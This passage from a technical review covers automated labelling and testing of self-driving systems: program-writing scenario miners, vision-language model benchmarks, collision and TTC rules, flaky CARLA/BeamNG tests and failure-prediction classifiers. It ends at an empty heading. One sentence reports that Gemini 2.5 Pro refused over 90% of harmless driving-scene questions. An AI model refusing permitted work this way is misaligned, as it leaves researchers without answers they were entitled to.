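CLIP failed largely because the images were cropped. A picture of one car at one moment does not show that the car is cutting in, because a cut-in involves a second vehicle and takes time. GroundingDINO tended to draw a box even when nothing matched, because every image in the relevant part of its training contained a match. When Davidson and colleagues published the work at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, they still concluded that off-the-shelf models perform poorly. But CLIP and GroundingDINO are both built for single images, and these tests do not show how a large current model would do with the whole video.

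### Letting a language model write the program

The method that worked best, RefProg, gives a language model the description, a list of object categories and the documentation of the 28 functions, but no sensor data. The model writes a short program that combines the functions, and the program then runs on the tracks. RefProg scored 50.1 with the same tracks as before.

Take the description "vehicle braking while changing lanes in front of the recording vehicle". Leaving out file paths, a program for it could be:

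```
vehicles = get_objects_of_category("VEHICLE")
ego      = get_objects_of_category("EGO_VEHICLE")
changing = changing_lanes(vehicles)
braking  = accelerating(vehicles, min_accel=-10, max_accel=-1)
both     = scenario_and([changing, braking])
result   = get_objects_in_relative_direction(
               ego, both, direction="forward", within_distance=30)
```

The first two lines collect all vehicles and the recording vehicle, which the dataset calls the ego vehicle. Each later line returns a list of track numbers with the times at which a condition holds. The braking condition is a forward acceleration below −1 metre per second squared, which the documentation gives as a reliable sign of braking. Suppose car 37 changes lanes from 6.0 to 9.5 seconds and brakes from 8.0 to 11.0 seconds, while car 12 changes lanes from 3.0 to 6.0 seconds and never brakes. `scenario_and` then leaves only car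 37, from 8.0 to 9.5 seconds. The last line keeps car 37 if it is ahead of the recording vehicle and within 30 metres of it at those times.

If the arguments `ego` and `both` in the last line were swapped, the program would run without an error but label the wrong events. It would return the recording vehicle at moments when it was ahead of a braking car.

An engineer can read such a program and see exactly what the label means, which is impossible with a CLIP score. Ramdhan and colleagues criticize RefProg because the same sentence can produce different code on different runs, and the system runs the code without checking it. A team can largely avoid both problems by reviewing a program once, saving it and using the saved version on every drive. A harder limit is that none of RefProg's 28 functions detects rain or darkness, so it cannot correctly answer a query about turning left in the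 rain.

The choice of language model also affects the results. In tests by Davidson and colleagues, 18.1% of the programs from a small Qwen model failed, and its HOTA-Temporal score was 31.6. Fewer failures did not always mean a higher score, since a program that runs can still describe the wrong scenario. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest failure rate, 0.5%, but scored 46.1, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed 2.9% of the time and scored 50.1.

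### The 2025 and 2026 challenges

Davidson and colleagues opened the benchmark to other teams in a challenge at CVPR 2025. Eight teams had entered when it closed in June, and four beat RefProg. *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the full ranking for the following year. The table shows the three leading entries from each year and the RefProg baseline.

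| Year | Entry | HOTA-Temporal | Timestamp balanced accuracy | Log balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Zeekr UMCV | 53.4 | 76.6 | 66.3 |
| 2025 | Mi3 UCM | 52.4 | 77.5 | 65.8 |
| 2025 | ZXH | 52.1 | 76.1 | 66.5 |
| 2025 | RefProg (baseline) | 50.1 | 74.6 | 71.8 |
| 2026 | HYU_OASIS | 38.5 | 74.3 | 77.1 |
| 2026 | MTL (Argonaut) | 37.0 | 75.5 | 80.8 |
| 2026 | MISI (AutoMine) | 36.4 | 77.2 | 76.3 |
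| 2026 | RefProg (baseline) | 26.3 | 68.1 | 70.5 |

HOTA-Temporal scores were lower in 2026 evidently because the test became harder or the scoring stricter, not because labellers got worse. RefProg fell from 50.1 to 26.3, and SM-Agent, which won in 2025, scored 23.3 on the 2026 ranking. Scores are therefore comparable only within a year. The winner beat RefProg by 3.3 points in 2025 and by 12.2 in 2026.

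In 2025, the three leading teams mostly improved how the language model wrote its code. Some gave it worked examples or let it handle many descriptions together. Chen and Greer's *Technical Report for Argoverse2 Scenario Mining Challenges on Iterative Error Correction* (2025) describes a loop that returns the error message to the model whenever a program crashes, for up to five rounds. All three teams raised HOTA-Temporal, but they were worse than RefProg at deciding whether a log contained the scenario, which is a drawback for a tester who wants a clean collection of examples.

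AutoMine, the 2026 system from Cao and colleagues that came first for timestamp balanced accuracy, tries to correct programs that run but return the wrong thing, as well as programs that crash. It runs each program on several logs and summarizes the classes of the retrieved objects, how long they appeared, where they were relative to the recording vehicle, and how many logs came back empty. If a search for cyclists returns mostly cars, or nothing in any log, the language model uses this summary to revise the code.

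AutoMine also added functions that ask a vision-language model about, for instance, the colour of a traffic light, the road surface or whether a pedestrian is carrying something. To ask about one object, it draws the object's box on the full camera image, which keeps the surroundings that the CLIP crops had removed. Other functions now determine direction and position over several frames, so one bad measurement has less effect.

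The third addition was to clean the tracks before any program runs. AutoMine continues a track for a while after its object disappears, and reconnects fragments that match in place, time, class and size. It also tracks backwards from later frames to recover the early part of an object's path, and uses a vision-language model to remove boxes that contain no real object.

On the validation logs, a plain program-writing baseline scored 22.1. The score rose to 24.0 with cleaned tracks, then to 31.5 with the new functions, 34.0 with self-repair and 35.0 with reworded descriptions. The functions helped most, but Cao and colleagues added the visual functions and the sturdier motion functions in one step, so their figures don't show how much each kind contributed.

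More checking did not always improve results much. Deng and colleagues used one coding agent to write the programs and another to review them. A vision-language model then examined the driving frames and discarded the output if it classified the event as absent. Their entry finished eleventh with a score of 27.9, only 1.6 points above RefProg, and its log balanced accuracy was slightly lower. They did not report the effect of each stage, so the cause is unclear, but a visual check can remove true events along with false ones.

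Chen and Greer's system first uses CLIP to choose the five most promising three-second windows in a log, and the program then searches only those. In their own tests on the original benchmark, HOTA-Temporal rose from 40.2 to 48.3 with this filter alone, and to 53.1 with retrieved code examples and a learned matcher between sentences and tracks. CLIP seems more useful for narrowing a search than for making the final decision.

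The filter also reduced the time per description and log from 42.7 to 24.4 seconds on one graphics card. At that rate, searching Argoverse's 1,000 logs for one description would take almost seven hours, and the logs contain about 4.2 hours of driving. A team could save some of this time by writing the program once for all logs, but searching a whole fleet's archive would still take a lot of computing.

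### What the models see in a driving sequence

The 2026 entries used vision-language models to label appearance but computed motion from tracks. A sensitivity study, *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz, 2026), supports this division. The study tested more than 25 models on short series of frames from driving videos, with seven multiple-choice questions about each series, such as whether the recording vehicle was accelerating. It varied the number of frames, the time between them, the image resolution and the layout.

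The best model, Qwen-VL-Max, answered 57% of the questions correctly. Averaged over all the settings, the models' F1 scores varied widely by question:

| Question | Range of F1 across models |
|---|---|
| Moving, stopping or stopped | 0.73–0.91 |
| Traffic light present | 0.61–0.90 |
| Curved road | 0.50–0.73 |
| Following another vehicle | 0.29–0.63 |
| Direction of travel | 0.08–0.33 |
| Speed | 0.12–0.32 |
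| Acceleration | 0.07–0.25 |

Acceleration is the hardest question for the models, but it can be calculated with simple arithmetic when the tracks are good. Tracks contain no information about weather, which Ramdhan and colleagues labelled with a small Gemini model. The model's F1 against human labels was 0.94 for weather and 0.98 for road surface condition.

Five people who watched animated versions of the sequences got 62% to 65% right. The published table gives 54%, 57% and 63% for three people who saw the same still frames as the models. The third person's scores look like a copying error, because all eleven are identical to those of someone who watched the animations. If so, people who saw only stills did no better overall than the best model, although they were better at judging acceleration.

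The input settings mattered about as much as the choice of model. Using three or four frames instead of one raised accuracy by a relative 31.5%, and further frames added little. Accuracy was 59% with frames one second apart and 51% with frames 0.2 seconds apart. Four frames spaced one second apart cover three seconds, long enough for a typical lane change, while four spaced 0.2 seconds apart cover 0.6 seconds and look nearly identical. Models also did better when the frames were combined into one image than when they were given separately.

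The absolute scores call for caution, partly because the reference labels come from captions. When a caption does not mention a traffic light or a change of speed, the reference answer is "none", so some answers marked wrong may be right. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Brusnicki and colleagues had to exclude Gemini 2.5 Pro because it refused more than 90% of the questions, but these refusals do not measure what it could see.

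### Where the errors come from

Davidson and colleagues ran RefProg on Argoverse's human-annotated tracks and on tracks from a detector. HOTA-Temporal was 64.8 with the annotated tracks and 50.1 with the detector's, so imperfect tracks account for about 15 points of the shortfall from 100. The other 35 points were lost even with annotated tracks, mostly because the program did not match the description.

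**Ambiguous wording** accounts for many of these mismatches. The program above requires braking and changing lanes at the same moment, so it misses a driver who finishes the lane change and then brakes. Many people would describe both cases with the same sentence. When AutoMine rewords a description, it must not exchange "passing" for "overtaking", "stopped" for "parked" or "near" for "next to". The difference between "stopped" and "parked" matters in RefAV, for example, because its `stationary` function returns objects that moved less than 2 metres during the whole time they were observed. This suits parked cars, but a program that uses the function for "stopped car" will miss every car that waits at a red light and then drives on.

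The documentation can mislead the language model too. The published listing for the function that compares two vehicles' directions of travel defines "same" twice, once as a difference of 0 to 45 degrees and once as 45 to 135 degrees, which should read "perpendicular". Engineers who build such a labeller need to test the function descriptions as carefully as the functions.

Broken tracks are most harmful to labels that describe a sequence of events. Ramdhan and colleagues define a cut-in from the right in three steps. A car drives in the lane to the right, enters the recording vehicle's lane, and is then close and directly ahead. The same car has to complete all three steps, so if the tracker gives it a new number as it crosses the line, neither number is linked to the full sequence and the cut-in is missing from the results.

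Their handwritten formulas remove most of the uncertainty about wording, so the effect of the tracks is easier to see. For following another vehicle within 30 metres, F1 was 0.61 when the labeller had to name the right vehicle and 0.80 when only the timing counted. The labeller picked the wrong vehicle especially often in dense traffic and on streets lined with parked cars. These errors matter less if a tester only wants clips for review, but they spoil any measurement of the followed vehicle's speed or the gap to it. If the tracker loses an object, the autonomous vehicle's own perception system may lose it too.

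Rare classes are hard to find and evaluate. Ramdhan and colleagues wanted to label school buses that had stopped with their stop signs extended, a situation in which Waymo's driving has led to a US federal investigation. None of the school buses in the Argoverse logs they used does this, so they collected seven dashcam videos from the internet. Counted by whole video, the system found all seven but also flagged seven others by mistake.

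Its log balanced accuracy was therefore above 99%, although half of its flags were wrong. Such events are far rarer in a fleet archive than seven in 857 recordings, so nearly all flags there would be false at the same error rate. When a detection had to identify the right bus for at least half of the event, the number found fell to four of seven. With so few examples, the true recall could be between about 18% and 90%.

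Testers can also look for danger without naming a class. *Vision and Language* (Greer, Keskar and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP to compare each frame with phrases for a hazard and for a normal driving scene, and flags a hazard when the difference between the two similarity scores passes a threshold. This could catch a deer or a falling ladder that nobody had listed. However, the researchers tuned the thresholds on the same labelled videos that they used for evaluation, so the method would probably perform worse on new roads.

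### Moving to another city, sensor set or dataset

A labeller that works on one fleet's recordings may do worse on another's, and how much worse is largely unknown. In January 2026, Chen and Greer described Argoverse 2 as the only dataset available for scenario mining. It covers six cities, but none of the studies above reports results by city or tunes a labeller on some cities and tests it on another. Brusnicki and colleagues built their test software to work with four datasets but published model scores for only one.

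Differences between cities are likely to affect labelling accuracy. Davidson and colleagues give the example of the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver quickly turns left before oncoming traffic sets off. A labeller tuned on cities without this habit might label it a dangerous failure to yield. RefAV leaves out objects more than 50 metres away, because current trackers are unreliable at that range. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a labeller would work on motorways, where a car can cut in 70 metres ahead and still require a response.

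Published tests have measured the effects of smaller changes. With four different trackers on the same logs, RefProg's HOTA-Temporal score ranged from 41.7 to 50.1. In Chen and Greer's tests, switching to a weaker tracker lowered RefProg's score by 4.7 points but their own system's by only 1.2, perhaps because their system's image filter does not depend on tracks. Reducing the detections from ten to two per second lowered the score by 3.1 points with one detector and did not lower it with another. The result for a third detector is unusable because most of its published scores duplicate those of the first.

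Removing sensors has a much larger effect. Ramdhan and colleagues detected cut-ins with an F1 of 0.86 using accurate positions and a detailed map, 0.81 without the map, and 0.33 using camera images alone. A developer who moves a labeller from lidar-equipped cars to ordinary dashcams should expect a similar loss unless the camera software is much better than theirs. The true drop may be somewhat smaller, because the accurate positions came from the same annotations as the reference labels.

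More datasets are coming. NVIDIA's *AV Causal Scenario Retrieval Challenge*, which closed to entries in November 2026, uses about 2,000 queries and more than 600 videos. It scores systems by *R-Precision*. If five videos match a query, the score is the fraction of those five that appear in the first five results. Systems must rank whole videos, so their scores will not be directly comparable with HOTA-Temporal scores, but teams could run one system on both datasets.

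Until such comparisons exist, a team can measure the loss by having people label a random sample of drives from the new city. Ramdhan and colleagues' reference labels contain 64 cut-ins from the right in 850 logs of 15 seconds. At that rate, people would have to watch about five and a half hours of video to find 100 cut-ins. A sample of 100 is enough to estimate a recall of 80% to within about 8 percentage points. Random sampling would take far too long for an event as rare as a stopped school bus, so the team would have to stage the event or search for it by other means.

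## What counts as a failed test

Testers label each run pass or fail to record how well the ADS handled the situation, which scenario labels don't show. Classifiers that predict test outcomes learn from these pass/fail labels, so they also learn any errors that the pass/fail rule or the simulator introduces.

### Common rules

Most rules measure something during the run and compare it with a threshold. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, used four such rules for simulated town driving. A vehicle breaks the lane rule if it strays more than 0.5 metres from the centre of its lane without changing lanes. It breaks one of the two collision rules if it comes within 0.5 metres of another vehicle or a fixed object, so a near miss counts as a collision. It breaks the fourth rule if it is more than 1 metre from its destination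 when time runs out.

Distance alone doesn't show how quickly a crash is approaching. *Time to collision* (TTC) is the time until impact if both vehicles kept their current speed and direction. When one vehicle is behind another,

TTC = gap / (speed of the rear vehicle − speed of the front vehicle)

A gap of 30 metres that closes at 10 metres per second gives a time to collision (TTC) of 3 seconds. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) counts a cut-in test as failed if TTC drops below 0.5 seconds. It counts an emergency-braking test as failed if the vehicle is still moving within 1 metre of a pedestrian.

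Time to collision (TTC) can miss the danger of following too closely. If a car follows 3 metres behind another at the same speed, TTC is infinite because the gap is not closing, but the rear car would have almost no time to react if the front one braked. A *safety distance* rule covers this case by requiring a gap that grows with speed, such as a two-second gap, which is 60 metres at 30 metres per second. However, the test vehicle would break that rule as soon as another car cut in 40 metres ahead, so the tester has to allow it some time to drop back.

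Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second cuts in 1.4 metres ahead of a test vehicle travelling at 23. The test vehicle immediately brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit on a dry road. It matches the other car's speed after about 0.4 seconds, by which time the gap has shrunk to 0.84 metres. The verdict depends on the rule:

| The run fails if | Measured in this run | Verdict |
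|---|---|---|
| the vehicles touch | 0.84 m | pass |
| the gap falls below 0.5 m | 0.84 m | pass |
| the gap falls below 1 m | 0.84 m | fail |
| TTC falls below 0.5 s | 0.47 s | fail |
| the test vehicle leaves its lane | stays in lane | pass |

A classifier trained with the 1-metre rule would learn to predict failure for this cut-in, while one trained with the 0.5-metre rule would learn to predict a pass. Each prediction would be correct under its own rule, but a tester can't compare the failure rates the two classifiers predict.

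Some thresholds have little to do with safety. In *SensoDat*, Birchler, Rohrbach and colleagues (2024) published 32,580 simulated tests, labelled by how far the car left its lane. They chose a threshold that would roughly balance passes and failures, which helps in training a classifier. With that threshold, 12,654 tests (39%) failed. This share depends on the threshold as much as on the quality of the driving, so it would be misleading as a failure rate.

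### Rules that one run cannot settle

Myers and Saigol distinguish *prescriptive* rules, which an ADS must never break, from *risk-based* rules, which limit how often something bad may happen. Causing a collision when everyone else behaves reasonably breaks a prescriptive rule, so a single case fails the ADS. Collisions caused by someone else's reckless driving fall under risk-based rules, because even a good driver can't avoid all of them. They also apply risk-based rules to reduced safety margins, since a vehicle may have to drive too close to one car to avoid hitting another.

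Under a risk-based rule, each run gets a severity level instead of a pass or fail. The tester combines the levels from many runs with the exposure (how often vehicles meet that type of scenario) and compares the resulting rate with the regulator's limit. If vehicles meet a scenario once every 10 hours and one encounter in 1,000 ends in a minor collision, the rate is one minor collision per 10,000 hours. A classifier that predicts only "pass" or "fail" doesn't give the severity levels this calculation needs.

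Myers and Saigol considered a simpler alternative, in which an ADS fails whenever it does worse than a reference driving program. They rejected it because the regulator would have to build and verify that program, and developers might have to imitate it. Their own system records speeds and distances in a log and applies the rules afterwards. If a rule changes, a team can relabel its old runs and retrain its classifiers without repeating the simulations, provided the log contains the right measurements.

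### Flaky tests

A test is *flaky* if its verdict can change when a tester repeats it with the same ADS and the same settings. Amini and colleagues call this *hard* flakiness. They use *soft* flakiness for variation in the measured value, whether or not the verdict changes, and calculate it as the largest value minus the smallest over repeated runs. If the smallest gap to another car is 0.7 metres in one run and 0.3 metres in the next, the soft flakiness is 0.4 metres. If the test requires a gap of at least 0.5 metres, it is also hard flaky, because the first run passes and the second fails.

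Many tests in the CARLA simulator give different results when repeated. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with the driving system TransFuser++. They counted how often the vehicle broke each of eight rules, such as those against hitting other vehicles and running red lights. The counts differed between runs in 40 scenarios (31.3%), which they called potentially flaky. In one of these scenarios, the test vehicle met a red car at a four-way stop. It got through safely in one run and hit the red car in another. In other runs the two cars blocked each other, and in one of those the test vehicle then tried to force its way through and hit both the car and a motorcyclist.

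Measurements sometimes varied even when the vehicle did the same thing in every run. In all ten runs of one scenario, a software fault made the vehicle drive straight through a street barrier, but CARLA reported between zero and five collisions per run.

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the experiment with a newer version of CARLA and 220 shorter scenarios, and found that 96 of them (43.6%) were flaky. The simpler simulator MetaDrive had no flaky scenarios among 200 in the first study and 3 among 1,000 in the second. But MetaDrive ran a different driving system on easier roads, so part of the difference may not be due to the simulator.

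These percentages overstate how often a pass/fail verdict would change between runs. A scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others counts as flaky, although it breaks a no-collision rule every time. In one CARLA cut-in scenario, the other car sometimes pulled ahead of the test vehicle before changing lanes, which led to a severe crash that ended the drive. In another run, the other car changed lanes while still behind, and the test vehicle recovered from a milder collision. Both runs fail, but their severity levels would be very different.

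Ten runs are too few to find every flaky test. If a test fails in 10% of runs, the chance that ten runs all pass is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Runs of the same simulated test can differ because simulators do many calculations in parallel, and the order can change from run to run. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A tiny difference in position can then grow until a different car reaches a junction first. In nearly all the CARLA scenarios, the runs had begun to differ within the simulator's first few sensor readings, so the main source of the variation seems to be how the simulator sets up a scenario.

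Amini and colleagues measured hard flakiness directly, again with ten runs per test. The rates depended heavily on the simulator, the driving system and the rule:

| Simulator and driving system | Tests whose verdict changed, by rule |
|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 4–16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (separate modules) | 0–6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one neural network) | 0–40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 22–74% |
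| BeamNG, built-in driver on an empty one-lane road | 1% |

*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), which presents the failure predictor SDC-Scissor, reports a similarly low rate of flaky tests, between 1% and 5% depending on the definition of failure. The researchers removed these tests from their dataset, which made the labels cleaner but also excluded tests near the boundary between passing and failing. Scores on the remaining tests therefore don't show how well a classifier handles borderline tests.

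There are good reasons to keep flaky tests. Two members of Amini's team watched repeated runs of 40 flaky tests and found only one that broke the laws of physics, in which the streets disappeared beneath the car. The others showed unstable steering or ordinary differences in behaviour, such as a car hitting another vehicle in some runs but not others. These may be real weaknesses in the ADS. Among 1,000 tests of Pylot, 66 broke the rule on distance to other vehicles at least once in ten runs, while single runs revealed only 19.

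A team that keeps flaky tests should label them according to its aim. If the aim is to find faults, one failure in ten runs is enough to label the test a failure. To estimate how often the ADS crashes, the team should instead record the share of failed runs, here 10%, because labeling the whole test a failure would greatly overstate the crash rate.

### Predicting flakiness from one run

To avoid running every test ten times, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to flag flaky tests after a single run. The classifiers received the test's settings, such as the vehicles' starting positions, and the values measured in that run. For the reference labels, the researchers ran 1,000 tests ten times in each of three set-ups. They labelled a test flaky if any measured value varied by more than 5% of the largest variation found for that measure.

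The labels therefore describe soft flakiness. A test in which the nearest car is 10 metres away in one run and 20 metres away in the next can count as flaky even if it always passes. Amini and colleagues compared their classifiers with a simple method that runs each test twice and flags it if the results differ by more than the same threshold. The last column below, calculated from their published counts, shows the score for flagging every test.

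| Set-up | F1, classifier after one run | F1, comparison of two runs | F1, flagging every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA autopilot | 0.85 | 0.54 | at least 0.78 |
| CARLA with Pylot | 0.82 | 0.61 | at most 0.59 |
| BeamNG | 0.96 | 0.83 | at least 0.81 |

The Pylot result is the most convincing, because about two-thirds or more of the tests in the other two set-ups were flaky by this definition, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. The CARLA autopilot's F1 of 0.85 is lower than both its published precision (0.89) and recall (0.93), which suggests an error in at least one of the three numbers. The F1 scores for all three set-ups are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best of 16 classifiers for each using the same data that produced the scores.

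The classifiers can still save time. Amini and colleagues used one to decide which tests to repeat, up to ten runs each, and a second to decide after each repeat whether to continue. For Pylot, this took 3,631 simulations, compared with 7,391 for the simple method and 10,000 for running every test ten times. The worst results it found were about as bad as those found by the simple method. The saving was only 17% for the CARLA autopilot, and on BeamNG the classifiers needed 6% more simulations.

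### Debugging a failure that comes and goes

Flakiness also makes it harder to find out why a test failed. Engineers often use *delta debugging*, which cuts a failing test into pieces, runs them, keeps a smaller version that still fails, and repeats until nothing more can be removed. The method depends on each run producing a reliable result. If a shortened test passes by chance, the engineer may conclude that the removed part caused the failure.

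In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) run each shortened test repeatedly and check statistically whether the same kind of failure still occurs. Faster versions of their method accept promising cuts provisionally, then undo any that repeated runs don't confirm. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, apparently because the removed parts had added random variation.

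Valle and colleagues tested the method on an elevator system, a mobile robot and a robot arm, not on cars. The method could well help with long drives, since a test that starts shortly before the failure gives small differences less time to grow. It would help less with variation that arises when the simulator sets up the scenario, as happens in CARLA.

### When simulators disagree

Repeating a test in one simulator can't expose an error that the simulator makes every time. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes a test of one lane-keeping system on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

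Sorokin and colleagues' method, MultiSim, looks for failures that don't depend on the simulator. It starts with random roads and runs each one in two simulators. It then combines and alters the most promising roads to make new ones, favouring those on which the car drives badly in both simulators and by a similar amount. The researchers count a failure as valid if it also occurs in the other simulators. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator. An earlier method, which searches in two simulators separately and then merges the results, reached 65%.

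They also trained a random forest to predict which roads the simulators would disagree on, so that the search could skip them. This raised the median number of valid failures and made the results more consistent between searches.

Agreement between simulators is useful evidence that a real car would fail, but not proof. Simulators that share a simplification, such as how tyres grip a wet road, can produce the same wrong result. A failure that appears in only one simulator may be real if only that simulator models the cause, but MultiSim would give it low priority. Track tests of a sample of failures found by several simulators, and of failures found by only one, would show how often each error occurs.

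To save computing time, *SimFusion* pairs a fast, simplified simulator with a slower, more realistic one and trains a classifier to predict whether a test would get the same verdict in both. If the classifier predicts a match with high confidence, the test runs in the fast simulator, and otherwise in the slow one. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both simulators to train the classifier. The verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for the driving system Autoware Mini and 62.3% for the motion planner FrenetiX.

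These figures make the fast simulators look better than they are. Nearly all the agreement was on passes, and the simulators agreed on a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published precision and recall, is 0.04 for one system and −0.13 for the other, which means agreement was about what chance would predict, or lower. Sorokin and colleagues write that the fast simulators mostly erred by missing failures, but the same precision and recall imply that false alarms were more common.

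The agreement classifiers reached F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.86 in two tests of Autoware Mini and 0.75 for FrenetiX. These scores are weak evidence that the classifiers learned much, because a program that always predicted agreement would score about 0.88 for Autoware Mini and 0.77 for FrenetiX. SimFusion found 17% more failures for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX than a version that chose the simulator at random, which is better evidence of learning.

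Overall, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search that used only the slow simulator, with 31% fewer slow simulations. The method is good at finding failures, but its passes are much less reliable. When the researchers reran a sample of the fast simulator's passes in the slow one, 20% failed in the emergency-braking test and 16% failed for FrenetiX. A team that trains an outcome classifier on such passes would label some dangerous scenarios as safe.

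### People and learned judges

Some kinds of bad driving are hard to define with a threshold. Myers and Saigol want an ADS to be considerate to other road users, and note that existing regulations use standards such as a "careful and competent" driver. People can judge such driving by watching a run, but *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* warns that experts' judgements of simulated tests depend on their experience and knowledge, and may be subjective.

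A trained model can apply one standard to far more driving than people could watch. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes such a system, the Waymo Critic, which looks for undesirable behaviour on the road and in simulation. It assesses safety, compliance with traffic law, how smoothly the car turns and how comfortable its braking feels. The Critic examines millions of road miles each week and tens of billions of simulated miles, so engineers can focus on the most complex cases.

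One common way to train a judge of quality is to show people two examples and ask which is better. The model gives each example a score s, and training adjusts the scores to fit the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If drive A scores one point higher than drive B, the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. People don't have to give exact ratings, but the scores only rank drives. Both drives in a pair may be unsafe, so somebody still has to decide which score is low enough to fail.

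At Waymo's scale, even a very accurate judge makes many mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one mile in a million, it would produce 10,000 false alarms in 10 billion simulated miles. Missed failures are harder to notice, because engineers have no reason to look at drives the judge has passed. To measure how often the judge misses failures, a team has to have people rate a random sample that includes passed drives, without seeing the judge's verdicts. At least two people should rate each drive, so that the team can compare how often the judge agrees with people to how often people agree with each other.

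Waymo argues that its driving system risks "grading its own homework" without a good Critic to evaluate it. But Waymo builds both, and they may share mistakes if they learn from the same data or use the same perception output.

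## Predicting which tests will fail before running them

A pass/fail label normally requires a full simulation, whether a rule, a person or a learned judge assigns it. With *test selection*, the tester simulates fewer tests by running only those that a classifier predicts will fail.

The classifier learns from tests the team has already run, each described by features such as the length of the road or the number of other vehicles. Computing the features and the prediction for a new test takes a fraction of a second, while a simulation can take from ten seconds to several minutes. The features have to be known before the test starts, so they can't include anything the vehicle does during the test.

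### SDC-Scissor

Much of the published research concerns lane keeping. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* describes a selector, SDC-Scissor, for tests in the BeamNG simulator. In each test, a car drives alone along a flat road on a sunny day and fails if it leaves its lane. The tests differ only in the shape of the road.

SDC-Scissor describes each road with 16 numbers. Six of them describe the whole road: its length, the straight-line distance from start to finish, the total angle turned, and the numbers of left turns, right turns and straights. The other ten are the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of the turns' angles and of their radii. The radius of the tightest turn was the most informative feature.

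The researchers tried several standard models, and logistic regression gave the most stable results. It multiplies each feature x by a learned weight w, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

P(fail) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆))

The researchers collected test results for two driving programs. The simulator's built-in driver, BeamNG.AI, has a setting for how aggressively it drives, which they set to cautious, moderate and reckless values. The other program, Driver.AI, calculates the highest speed at which friction can hold the car in each turn, v = √(μrg), where μ is the friction coefficient, r is the radius of the turn and g is the acceleration of gravity. With μ = 0.8 and a radius of 20 metres, this speed is 12.5 metres per second, or 45 km/h.

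### Why the reported accuracy fell from 93% to 70%

The 2021 preprint of *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* reports an accuracy of up to 93.4%. The later version reports 70% accuracy, 65% precision and 80% recall. The preprint's results show that the two sets of figures describe different drivers, not a decline in the classifier. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the accuracy of always predicting the more common verdict.

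| Driver | Tests that failed | Best accuracy | Always the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamNG.AI, cautious | 26% | 66.2% | 74% |
| BeamNG.AI, moderate | 45% | 70.9% | 55% |
| BeamNG.AI, reckless | 96% | 93.4% | 96% |
| Driver.AI | 19% | 57.2% | 81% |

The 93.4% comes from the reckless driver, which left its lane on almost every road. A program that predicted failure every time would have done better. The later headline result is for the moderate driver, the only one for which a model did better than predicting the same outcome every time. Its three figures appear to be rounded from the 72.1% accuracy, 65.2% precision and 82% recall that the classifier reached in a six-hour trial.

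Accuracy understates some of the other results. The researchers trained the models on equal numbers of passing and failing tests, which makes a model more likely to predict the rarer outcome. For the cautious driver, logistic regression found 87% of the failing tests with a precision of 43%, which is useful when only 26% of tests fail. For Driver.AI, though, the same model's precision was 23%, hardly better than the 19% that random picks would achieve.

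A second table in both versions seems to contradict the later headline figures, giving a precision of 78% and a recall of 65% for the moderate driver's failing tests. The columns for passing and failing tests are probably swapped, because the table's figures imply that 55% of the tests failed, but the dataset has 45%. Exchanging the columns gives a precision of 65% and a recall of 78%, close to the headline figures.

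### What selection saves

In the six-hour trial, a program generated random roads and the moderate driver drove them. One version ran every road. A second used a classifier trained in advance on thousands of tests. A third started with 60 tests and retrained its classifier as results came in. The last column is calculated from the published recall.

| | Tests run | Failures found | Tests skipped | Failures among skipped tests |
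|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 472 | 195 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained in advance | 405 | 265 | 309 | about 58 |
| Retrained during the trial | 378 | 256 | 588 | about 176 |

The retrained classifier predicted that about 41% of the failing roads it was given would pass, yet testing with it revealed nearly as many failures as testing with the classifier trained in advance. Precision matters more than recall for a team that only wants examples of failure, because the team can replace missed roads by generating others with almost no effort.

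The retrained classifier learned only from tests it had predicted to fail, because those were the only ones that ran. If it wrongly classified a certain kind of road as safe, it never received the test results that could correct the error.

The comparison leaves out the time needed to produce the training data. Simulating 3,559 valid tests for the classifier trained in advance took more than 12 hours, twice as long as the trial. According to the later version, preparing the data takes substantial resources and is worthwhile only over a long period of testing.

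SDC-Scissor was also better at picking failing tests than a simple rule that selects the longest roads. Of the tests that logistic regression selected, 80% failed, compared with 60% for the longest roads and 43% for random picks. However, the percentages for the models and the length rule are all multiples of ten, which suggests that each selected only ten tests. If so, the difference is eight failures versus six, which could easily be luck.

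### The 2025 competition

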